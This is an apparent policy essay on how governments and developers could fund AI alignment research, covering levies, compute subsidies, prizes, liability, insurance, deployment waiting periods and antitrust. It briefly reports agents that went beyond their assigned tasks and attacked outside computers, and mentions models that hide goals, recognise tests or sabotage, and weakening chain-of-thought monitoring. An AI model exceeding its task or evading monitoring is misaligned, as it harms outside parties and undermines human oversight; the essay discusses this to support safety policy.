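Outside researchers need access to the most capable systems as well as money. They can test whether a model lies by using it as an ordinary customer would. To look for a hidden goal, they may need to see the model's internal calculations or retrain a copy, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally allow. Researchers can do both with open-weight models, but the results may not apply to stronger systems.

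Developers can contribute access to their models instead of money. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic promised a British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If a fund accepted credits as payment, it would have to decide what they were worth. At face value, a developer that spent $40 on computing to provide $100 of credits could settle a $100 debt for $40. Credits also don't necessarily let researchers examine a model's internals, so a fund would do better to collect cash and obtain deeper access separately.

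The AI Security Institute can already test leading models before release. Mint reports that its staff work under strict confidentiality agreements, which protect developers' secrets but are hard to reconcile with a fund that expects its researchers to publish. A grant agreement could let a developer remove specified technical details within a set period, such as 30 days, and send any dispute to an independent referee. Researchers could do the most sensitive work in a secure building, so they wouldn't need to take copies of a model away.

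The law that created the levy could require developers to provide this access, since under a voluntary arrangement they could refuse the most awkward studies. Without this access, the fund could still support theory, work on open-weight models and tests that need only ordinary access, but it could not support research on many of the most important questions about frontier systems.

### Developers that move or cut back

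Developers may threaten to leave a country that charges them. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative companies tend to move to countries with lower taxes. A levy on training compute or company headquarters would be particularly vulnerable to such moves. A levy on sales to local customers would apply wherever the developer was based, so a company that moved from London to Dubai would still owe the British levy on its sales in Britain.

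A country that applied the levy only to local sales would raise less. If Britain accounted for 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, a 1% levy on that revenue would raise about $54 million (£40 million) a year. That would still be two thirds of the AI Security Institute's planned budget before the extra £120 million.

Foreign governments may object as well. When European countries taxed the revenue of large digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened tariffs in return. Irwin and colleagues think countries acting together could resist such pressure better than a single country could. The United States could collect far more from a levy than most countries and wouldn't face this threat, but the White House has so far preferred voluntary agreements with developers.

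Crowding out is harder to prevent. Suppose a developer that spends $200 million a year on its own safety research has to pay a $100 million levy. If it cuts its own research by $40 million, total spending rises by only $60 million. India's most generous companies cut their social spending in much the same way.

The developer might argue for deducting its own safety spending from the levy. This would give it less reason to cut that spending, but would again encourage it to relabel other work as safety research. A better approach is to use the levy to fund work that developers are unlikely to do themselves, such as trying to prove that their safety methods don't work. Even if the developer then cut its own budget by $40 million, the $100 million would buy research that its own staff might never have had permission to publish.

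## Subsidies, compute prices, prizes and shared research

Governments can also try to get more safety research by making it cheaper or more profitable. They could pay part of a developer's research costs, reward whoever solves a particular problem, or promise to buy a safety tool that nobody has built yet. The money could come from a levy or general taxes. Rival developers can share research costs if competition law allows it.

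Companies will accept a subsidy more readily than a quota, but they can also use most of what it buys, especially computing power, for capability research.

### When expensive computing makes AI safer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival has a two-in-three chance of winning. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which can also impose a loss on every developer.

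Two formulas turn computing into results:

performance = B × (performance computing)ᵝ

safety = A × (safety computing)ᵅ ÷ (performance)ᶿ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive a developer is, while α and β measure how fast extra computing improves safety and performance. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves, and is zero if performance makes no difference.

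When a developer buys 1% more of both kinds of computing, its safety rises by about α% directly and falls by about θβ% because its AI performs better. Dearer computing makes developers buy less of both. Among identical developers it therefore raises safety only if θβ is larger than α, or

θ > α ÷ β

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and two developers each start with a safety of 4. The price of computing rises, and both developers cut each kind of computing by three quarters. This halves their performance and the direct benefit of their safety computing.

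| θ | Effect of the lower performance on safety | New safety | One developer avoids a disaster | Both avoid a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 | 67% (was 80%) | 44% (was 64%) |
| 1 | Doubles it | 4 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | Quadruples it | 8 | 89% | 79% |

In the full model, developers can also change how they split their computing. Jensen and colleagues solved this model numerically for many combinations of parameter values and found the same dividing line, but they did not prove the result.

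Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. If it is high, a levy on all computing could make AI safer, even if the government wasted the revenue and even though the levy would make alignment research more expensive. Falling computing prices would then make AI more dangerous even if policy didn't change. If θ is low, the levy would do harm.

### Which developer to subsidise

A government could instead offer cheap computing to one developer. Cloud companies already give some customers better terms, and Jensen and colleagues mention Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example.

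Unless θ is low, a small discount for one developer can reduce safety, because the extra performance it buys makes AI harder to control. A huge discount increases safety, because the rival can hardly compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap computing for safety instead of speed. As that developer's computing price approaches zero, the probability of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%. However, this assumes that developers care about performance only because it helps them win. A company that could charge customers more for a better model would have a reason to keep improving performance even without a rival. The government would also have created a near-monopoly on powerful AI.

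Subsidizing the less careful of two developers with a discount can make AI safer. Jensen and colleagues found many cases of this when one developer thought a disaster would cost it twice as much as its rival thought. If the careful developer gets the discount, its rival cuts precautions to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for that. If the less careful developer gets the discount, it has less need to cut corners, and the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up as its rival would.

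A developer can also be careful in the sense that it believes safety is expensive. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the careful developer when its rival thinks safety is almost free, but it can be better to subsidise the overconfident rival when the two disagree only somewhat about the cost. If every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful one isn't always better, even when the disagreement is large.

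Jensen and colleagues also tried a 50% discount when one developer got twice the performance from the same computing. For moderately high values of θ, subsidising the more productive developer was best, because its larger lead let it take more precautions. For very high values, subsidising nobody was best.

A government that wanted to back the more careful company would therefore need to know how much more careful it was, and every applicant would have reason to exaggerate its own care. The government could make the discount conditional on an agreed level of safety, an option Jensen and colleagues suggest for later research.

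### Rewards and punishments

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewarding safe developers with punishing unsafe ones. In its model, rival developers reward and punish each other, without a government. As in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, safe developers advance one step per round, while unsafe ones advance faster but risk losing everything they have earned.

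Some safe developers punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Others reward a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds it up. Either choice also slows the developer that makes it. Over time, developers tend to copy whoever earns the most.

Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If their risk of disaster is above 78%, developers end up choosing safety without any incentives. Below 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Between those levels, they would all be better off safe, but they tend to become unsafe.

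In this middle range, punishment usually worked at least as well as reward. Punishment could help even if the punisher lost as much speed as the offender, whereas a reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. With a reward that slows the giver by 1.5 steps per round and speeds up the recipient by three, developers that reward each other tend to displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44%, rather than 78%. In one such case, at a risk of 75%, rewards reduced unsafe development more than punishment did. But free riders, which accept rewards without giving any, always do better than the givers, so the givers remain rare.

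Rewards can make development both safer and faster. Strong punishment, unlike rewards, can stop developers from taking risks that would have benefited them as a group. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how high the risk is, and punishment when it is clearly high.

The case for rewards is weaker if speed itself is dangerous. In this model, a developer that takes precautions can safely go as fast as it likes, and a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, going faster than safety knowledge allows endangers everyone, so speeding up even careful developers could do harm. A government would do better to reward a careful developer with something it can't easily turn into speed, such as free testing of its safety methods by independent researchers.

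### Tax credits and matched funding

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. With a 20% credit, a developer that spends $100 million on safety research owes $20 million less. Lawmakers have to define safety research, set the rate and decide whether unprofitable companies get the credit in cash. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, so a credit that could only reduce tax on profits might not have helped it until later.

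The main objection is that the government would pay companies for research they would have done anyway. Some tax credits avoid part of this problem by covering only increases in spending, but that works badly in such a fast-growing industry. The developer in the earlier example always spends 6% of its research budget on safety, and its safety spending rises from $60 million to $240 million in a year. A 20% credit on the increase would give it $36 million even though safety's share of the budget hadn't changed.

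The credit could instead cover only safety spending above 6% of the research budget. The developer in this example would then get nothing until it raised safety's share. But the tax authority would have to check what counted as safety in every claim. Developers might relabel other costs as safety, as Chinese companies relabelled other costs as research to get a similar tax break.

A credit for research the developer would have done anyway works much like a general discount on computing, because the developer can spend the savings on capability. In Jensen and colleagues' model, such a discount makes AI less safe if θ is high.

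Matched funding partly avoids this problem. The government might add $1 to every $1 a developer gives to independent safety researchers. Even if the developer would have given its dollar anyway, the public dollar pays for more research and doesn't go back to the company. The rules have to specify which researchers and subjects qualify and cap the government's contribution.

Matching lets donors decide where public money goes. A developer may prefer to fund research on stopping users from misusing chatbots rather than a study of whether it can control its next model. An independent panel could choose the projects, although some companies would then give less.

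Credits and matching both fund work rather than success, so nobody has to define in advance what would count as solving alignment. This means the government also pays for failures, which is reasonable when nobody knows what will work.

### Prizes for solved problems

A prize pays only for a result, so the government doesn't have to guess who will succeed. The prize has to be large enough to cover the risk of failure. A team that would spend $5 million on a one-in-ten chance of winning needs a prize of at least $50 million to break even on average. Small teams may also need money in advance and access to frontier models.

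The organisers of a prize have to announce a test, a deadline, judges and rules about publication. Suppose they offer $50 million for a way to detect hidden goals. They could train 100 models, secretly give half of them a hidden goal, and pay the first team that classifies 95 correctly. The score would be clear, but a planted goal may leave different traces from one that emerged by accident, so a team could win with a method that fails on the models people worry about.

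Researchers have already tried smaller prizes. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, offered money for ways to make a model's answers reflect the information it has learned, even if people would prefer a false answer. It paid $274,000 for promising proposals, but none solved the problem.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, offered up to $100,000 for a task on which larger models did worse, since such tasks might give early warning of problems that grow with capability. The judges gave 11 third prizes and no first or second prizes. Even larger models later did better again on several of the winning tasks. An alignment method could similarly work on today's models and fail on the next ones, so organisers of a prize for alignment methods could pay half at once and the rest if the method still worked two years later.

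### The vaccine purchase commitment

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that meets a specification. The best-known example is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to get the vaccine to poor countries. Manufacturers would receive $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply. In return, they had to sell the rest for no more than $3.50 a dose.

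The specification was detailed. For example, the vaccine had to cover the strains that caused at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region, and the World Health Organization had to approve its quality. Manufacturers knew what they had to make and roughly what they would earn.

Well over 100 million children have since been vaccinated, though some would have been vaccinated without the commitment. But suitable vaccines already existed or were close to completion, so the money mainly encouraged companies to build factories and supply poorer countries. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that a purchase commitment can produce a new discovery.

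An alignment method would also be harder to specify than a vaccine. A government might want a model that causes a serious failure less than once in ten million tasks. To be 95% confident of that, testers would have to run about 30 million independent tasks without a serious failure. Even then, the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, a problem that vaccine trials don't have.

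A commitment to buy vaccines can pay by the dose, but any number of developers can copy a published alignment method, so the buyer would probably have to pay a lump sum. That would make the commitment almost the same as a prize. Purchase commitments are better suited to tools that developers would buy and keep using. For example, a government could promise to buy monitoring software that catches 99% of known kinds of sabotage and adds no more than 5% to computing costs, compared with about 20% for OpenAI's monitoring. The software might still miss kinds of sabotage that nobody had anticipated.

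### The comparison with clean energy

Supporters of alignment subsidies sometimes compare them with support for clean energy. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30. Governments paid for research and guaranteed good prices for solar electricity, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them. Eventually, people who didn't care about the climate bought panels to save money. Subsidies might likewise lower the alignment tax until even reckless developers wanted safer methods, much as developers all adopted RLHF.

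The comparison with solar power works best for known methods that are too expensive, such as some kinds of monitoring. A government can meter solar electricity and pay for each unit, but it has no similar way to measure alignment. Alignment may well become harder as AI improves, whereas solar panels don't become harder to make as people use more electricity. A subsidy could therefore make today's models cheaper to align while the cost of aligning their successors kept rising.

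Cheap solar power replaced some coal, but cheaper alignment could speed up the race by making AI more useful, as critics of RLHF think RLHF did. For alignment methods that nobody has discovered yet, early grants for solar research are a better example than later subsidies for solar electricity.

### Research that rivals pay for together

Without waiting for a government, developers can split the cost of research that none of them would pay for alone, though each will be tempted to let the others pay.

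Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. That October, the four companies and several philanthropists announced its AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research. The fund has mainly supported evaluations of models and research on biological and cyber dangers. In late 2025 it announced about $5 million for 11 projects. The forum took over the fund's management that year, after the organisation running it closed.

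This shows that rivals can fund outside research together, but $10 million is a small amount for them. At its third-quarter 2026 rate of sales, Anthropic alone takes in that much in less than two hours.

In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Infocom reports that he gave no details. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* mentions plans for an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told employees they would have to create it without relying on the American government to lead. The talks appeared to be about safety cooperation rather than a broad agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google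 DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. None of these reports mentions a shared research budget.

### Whether antitrust law needs an exemption

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Two airlines can warn each other about a faulty engine part, but they can't agree to run fewer flights. AI developers sharing a test for deception in their models is like the warning, while an agreement to delay new models looks more like cutting flights. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see such a delay as a way to limit output or slow innovation.

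American law already gives joint research some protection from antitrust suits. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh a joint research project's benefits to competition against its harms, and companies that notify the government in advance face smaller damages if they lose. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that this protection is only partial for companies that want to slow down together.

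Amodei wants a narrow exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thinks the three companies don't need one for their current work. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Infocom reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, fears the leaders would keep their lead by setting rules for everyone else. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him alongside Jonathan Kanter, a former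 head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

Similarly, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cybersecurity threats. Mondaq notes that this doesn't settle whether companies can coordinate the speed of development or the timing of releases. The government withdrew its broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

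Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves developers more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

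One of the Chamber's experts said a court might refuse to consider whether an agreement between AI developers reduced the risk of a catastrophe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would make buildings less safe. Official guidance can't change that precedent or stop private lawsuits. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

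Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. According to Claims Journal, their proposal became part of the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As described, the exemption would help developers warn each other when a safety method failed, but it wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down. Congress could instead order every frontier developer to slow down, which would make such an agreement unnecessary.

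## Liability, insurance and conditions on training and release

Governments can also make it expensive to neglect safety without setting how much developers must spend on it. They can make developers pay for the damage their models do, or stop them from training or releasing a model until they meet a safety standard. Each developer then decides how much safety research to do. Developers also gain less from relabelling other work as safety research, since the label doesn't make accidents less likely.

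### How liability enters the budget

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. Suppose a developer's AI agents have a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $5 billion. If the developer had to pay for all of it, its expected damages would be $50 million a year. Research that halved the chance would save it $25 million a year on average, so a developer that cared only about money would pay up to that much for the research. But if victims could recover only two fifths of their losses in court, the same research would be worth $10 million a year to the developer.

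Amodei wants to keep the existing liability rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, he wrote that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. He doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety, and Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage, agrees.

Under a reasonable-care rule, victims usually have to show that the developer skipped a precaution that a sensible company would have taken. This encourages developers to use known precautions but gives them little reason to discover new ones. For example, if nobody has invented a test for hidden goals, no court would blame a company for failing to use one.

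Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. American courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. A developer under strict liability would benefit from any research that prevented accidents, including research no other company had thought to do. But it would also pay for accidents it couldn't have prevented, which might keep some useful products off the market.

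### Damage that no company could pay for

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion. They have reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention is worth to everyone. If the company were worth $10 billion and posed the same risk, its owners' expected loss would be $10 million.

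Bankruptcy also removes the owners' financial reason to limit a disaster. A plan for shutting down a rogue system might limit the damage to $2 trillion instead of $10 trillion. That would save other people $8 trillion but save the owners nothing, because either amount would bankrupt the company. After the worst disasters, there might be no courts left to award damages.

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would allow them without either. He would also apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI.

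For example, suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does $2 million of damage. Experts convince the court that releasing the agent carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion more damage than the developer could pay. The expected value of that unpaid damage is $100 million, so the court adds $100 million to the $2 million.

This assumes that every such release leads to a small accident and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, each award has to be $1 billion for developers to pay for the whole risk on average. Developers would then have a financial reason to fund research on loss of control, even though they would not expect ever to pay for an actual catastrophe.

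The attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, shows what such a case might look like. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked outside computers. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei thought the incident did little tangible damage, but that more capable systems behaving the same way could do far more. An ordinary lawsuit would cover only the actual damage.

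Weil's plan depends on smaller accidents happening first, because an AI system that behaved perfectly until it could seize control would give courts nothing to punish beforehand. Experts would also disagree widely about the odds. If one said 1 in 10,000 and another said 1 in 10 million, the proper award in the hospital case would be $100 million by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second. The plan would give developers more reason to hide small accidents, so it would need strict reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers.

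American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in the hospital example they are 50 times as large. In 2007 it ruled that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the case. Legislators might write the payment into law as a penalty instead, but developers would surely challenge it.

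### Insurance that rewards safety work

Insurance can turn a remote chance of a lawsuit into a yearly expense. If a developer buys insurance against $10 billion of damages and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year, the annual premium has to be at least $100 million. Better monitoring that convinces the insurer the chance is only 0.5% can cut the premium by $50 million a year, even if there would never have been an accident.

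An insurer also has money at stake, so it has reason to check what a developer tells it. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could send people to test a developer's shutdown procedures. Weil would make insurance compulsory for developers of dangerous systems, so that a small company couldn't take risks it had no means of paying for.

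Insurance against AI catastrophes is hard to price. Car insurers have records of millions of crashes, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. Even ten years without a serious accident would be weak evidence that a developer's risk is low. A developer with a 1% annual risk has about a 90% chance of achieving that record, and one with a 5% annual risk still has about a 60% chance. By the tenth year, the developer would also be selling completely different models.

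Insurers also rely on accidents happening at different times. A bad driver in Ohio doesn't make drivers in Texas crash, but a fault in one AI model could affect millions of customers on the same day. An insurer that couldn't pay all those claims would exclude such events or limit its cover. The developer's premium would then reflect everyday mistakes much more than catastrophes.

American nuclear power companies share liability for large accidents. Each buys about $500 million of private insurance per site, and if an accident costs more, all of them have to contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. Since an accident at one plant can cost every company money, each has reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers could set up a similar fund. But US law also caps what the nuclear companies owe, so the public bears the rest of the cost of the largest accidents, which liability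 already handles worst.

### What meeting a safety condition is worth

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $2 billion a month, but the developer can't release it until it meets a safety standard. Research that shortens the wait by two months is then worth up to $4 billion to the developer.

The true value would usually be lower. If half of the new model's customers would otherwise have paid for the developer's older one, the extra revenue is only $1 billion a month. If serving those customers costs $400 million a month, two months are worth $1.2 billion in profit. If the research has a one-in-four chance of working, the developer should pay at most $300 million for it. That is still more than the $170 million that a 1% levy would have taken from Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

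A condition on training or release can therefore lead developers to spend heavily on safety without a spending quota, and that spending grows as models become more valuable. The condition also slows capability progress while safety research catches up.

But the money goes only to research that shortens the wait. A fixed 60-day wait for every developer, whatever it discovers, gives safety researchers more time but gives developers no new reason to hire them. The stage at which the rule applies also matters, because a developer that can't sell a model may still use it internally to build a better one.

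### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's essay proposes both fixed waiting periods and safety conditions. His proposal appears at length in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response from the AI Futures Project. Developers would have to disclose serious incidents, and assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

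Under Amodei's plan, the government could block the training, internal use or sale of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a defined procedure for this, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also favours blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This condition would reward safety research more directly than the rest of his plan, because better research would let a developer proceed sooner.

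Amodei's proposed waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He thinks it would be dangerous to let AI build its own successors without human involvement or understanding, which it can't yet do but may soon be able to. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

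Anthropic's voluntary wait, by contrast, is only 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

It delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company said no incident had caused the delay and promised to extend it if the work on safety and security wasn't good enough by January. Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

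Anthropic set these conditions and will itself judge whether they are met. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin.

### How to check a waiting period

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a way to make a wait verifiable. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It would send an auditor a short code calculated from a checkpoint's exact contents, which works like a fingerprint. The auditor could later confirm that the developer had used this checkpoint and no other, without ever having a copy of it.

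The developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait might start at 10 days and gradually rise to 90, since some problems appear only after agents have worked for a long time or in large groups. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

Training could continue during the wait. If the law stopped it, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would apply only when a model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a developer could try to avoid the wait by claiming that a new model was only slightly better. annawang proposes a penalty for claims that turn out to be wrong but doesn't say how large it should be.

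### How much time the waits would buy

A 60-day wait to use a new model delays a company's research by less than 60 days, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the new model would make researchers 20% faster. Without it, they need 60 days for work they could have done in 50, so the wait delays them by ten days. These delays add up if every later model has to wait as well.

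Lifland estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, assuming the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
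|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

These estimates aren't independent, since they come from the same forecasting group's model, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period wouldn't provide that much time.

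Anthropic's six-week training delay has even less effect in Lifland's model, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods during the delay and use them when training starts. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses it to make its models harder to steal.

### Pachocki's shared limits

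On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. They would then set a higher limit. Altman supports the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*.

Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of *n* tokens, and let *p*₁ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Then

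log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

A perfect predictor would score zero. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, using natural logarithms. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's own scores, which come from code that its models hadn't seen in training. The last column converts each score into a typical probability, assuming OpenAI also used natural logarithms.

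| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

This measure may give warning of new capabilities before anyone knows what to test for, but Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers use different data, and perplexity doesn't translate directly into performance on particular tasks. Letting a model reason at length before it answers also makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a much more powerful system.

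Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the first has a log-perplexity of 1, the second's is 0.77, which makes it look far more advanced. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this distortion.

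Pachocki suggested that the limit could be lifted, for example, once there is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get less reliable as models improve. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the plan.

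A shared milestone could make alignment research very valuable. If four developers would each earn an extra $2 billion a month beyond the limit, a method that let them all cross it two months sooner would be worth up to $16 billion. But the discoverer would get only $4 billion of this, and each developer might wait for another to do the work. If each developer had to meet the standard separately, the discoverer could get ahead of its rivals but would have a strong reason to keep its method secret. A rule could let the discoverer proceed first on condition that it published the method.

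### Moving resources once a threshold is passed

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research likely to create severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers and developing new applications, or to research that made further automation safer. This safety research could improve the models themselves or help society withstand their effects, for instance through better defences against cyberattacks.

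IFP argues that capabilities could still improve much faster under the plan than they do today. This might make the plan more acceptable to people who fear that slowing AI would delay new medicines. People who expect rapid self-improvement and people who doubt it can also agree on the rule now, since it would have no effect unless the threshold was reached.

The plan wouldn't necessarily produce more alignment research. Companies would usually choose serving customers over studying hidden goals, because customers pay. A government that wanted alignment research would have to reserve some of the resources for it or offer better terms to companies that did it. IFP leaves open whether the government should influence companies' choice.

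It also leaves the thresholds to later analysis. Its 23 immediate recommendations mostly concern preparation, such as developing technology to verify what developers are doing. It proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which would write guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities.

### The rules in force

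None of these proposals is law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord, which largely leaves the companies to police themselves and sets no limit on speed. Mint reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

State laws are enforceable, but they mainly require developers to publicly describe their safety practices. Some also require outside audits. Anthropic supported several of these laws, but Amodei argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. The penalties are also small for large companies. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 22 minutes of revenue for a developer earning $2 billion a month.

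Disclosure can still make it easier to hold a company liable. If a company publishes a safety procedure and then ignores it, an injured customer has much better evidence that the company failed to take reasonable care.

### Who benefits from the rules

Critics say strict rules, like the antitrust exemption, would protect the leading companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to get rules that suited it. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. He thinks large developers with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

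Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. Even if they do, they could still propose rules that help their own company. A $5 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

How these rules affect competition between large and small companies depends on whom they cover. If they apply only to models at the frontier, a start-up that builds products with someone else's model won't need an audit. A waiting period like annawang's could hurt the leader most, because a follower whose model was no better than existing ones might not have to wait. Liability is harder on small companies if they have to insure against enormous losses, though they can also cause such losses.

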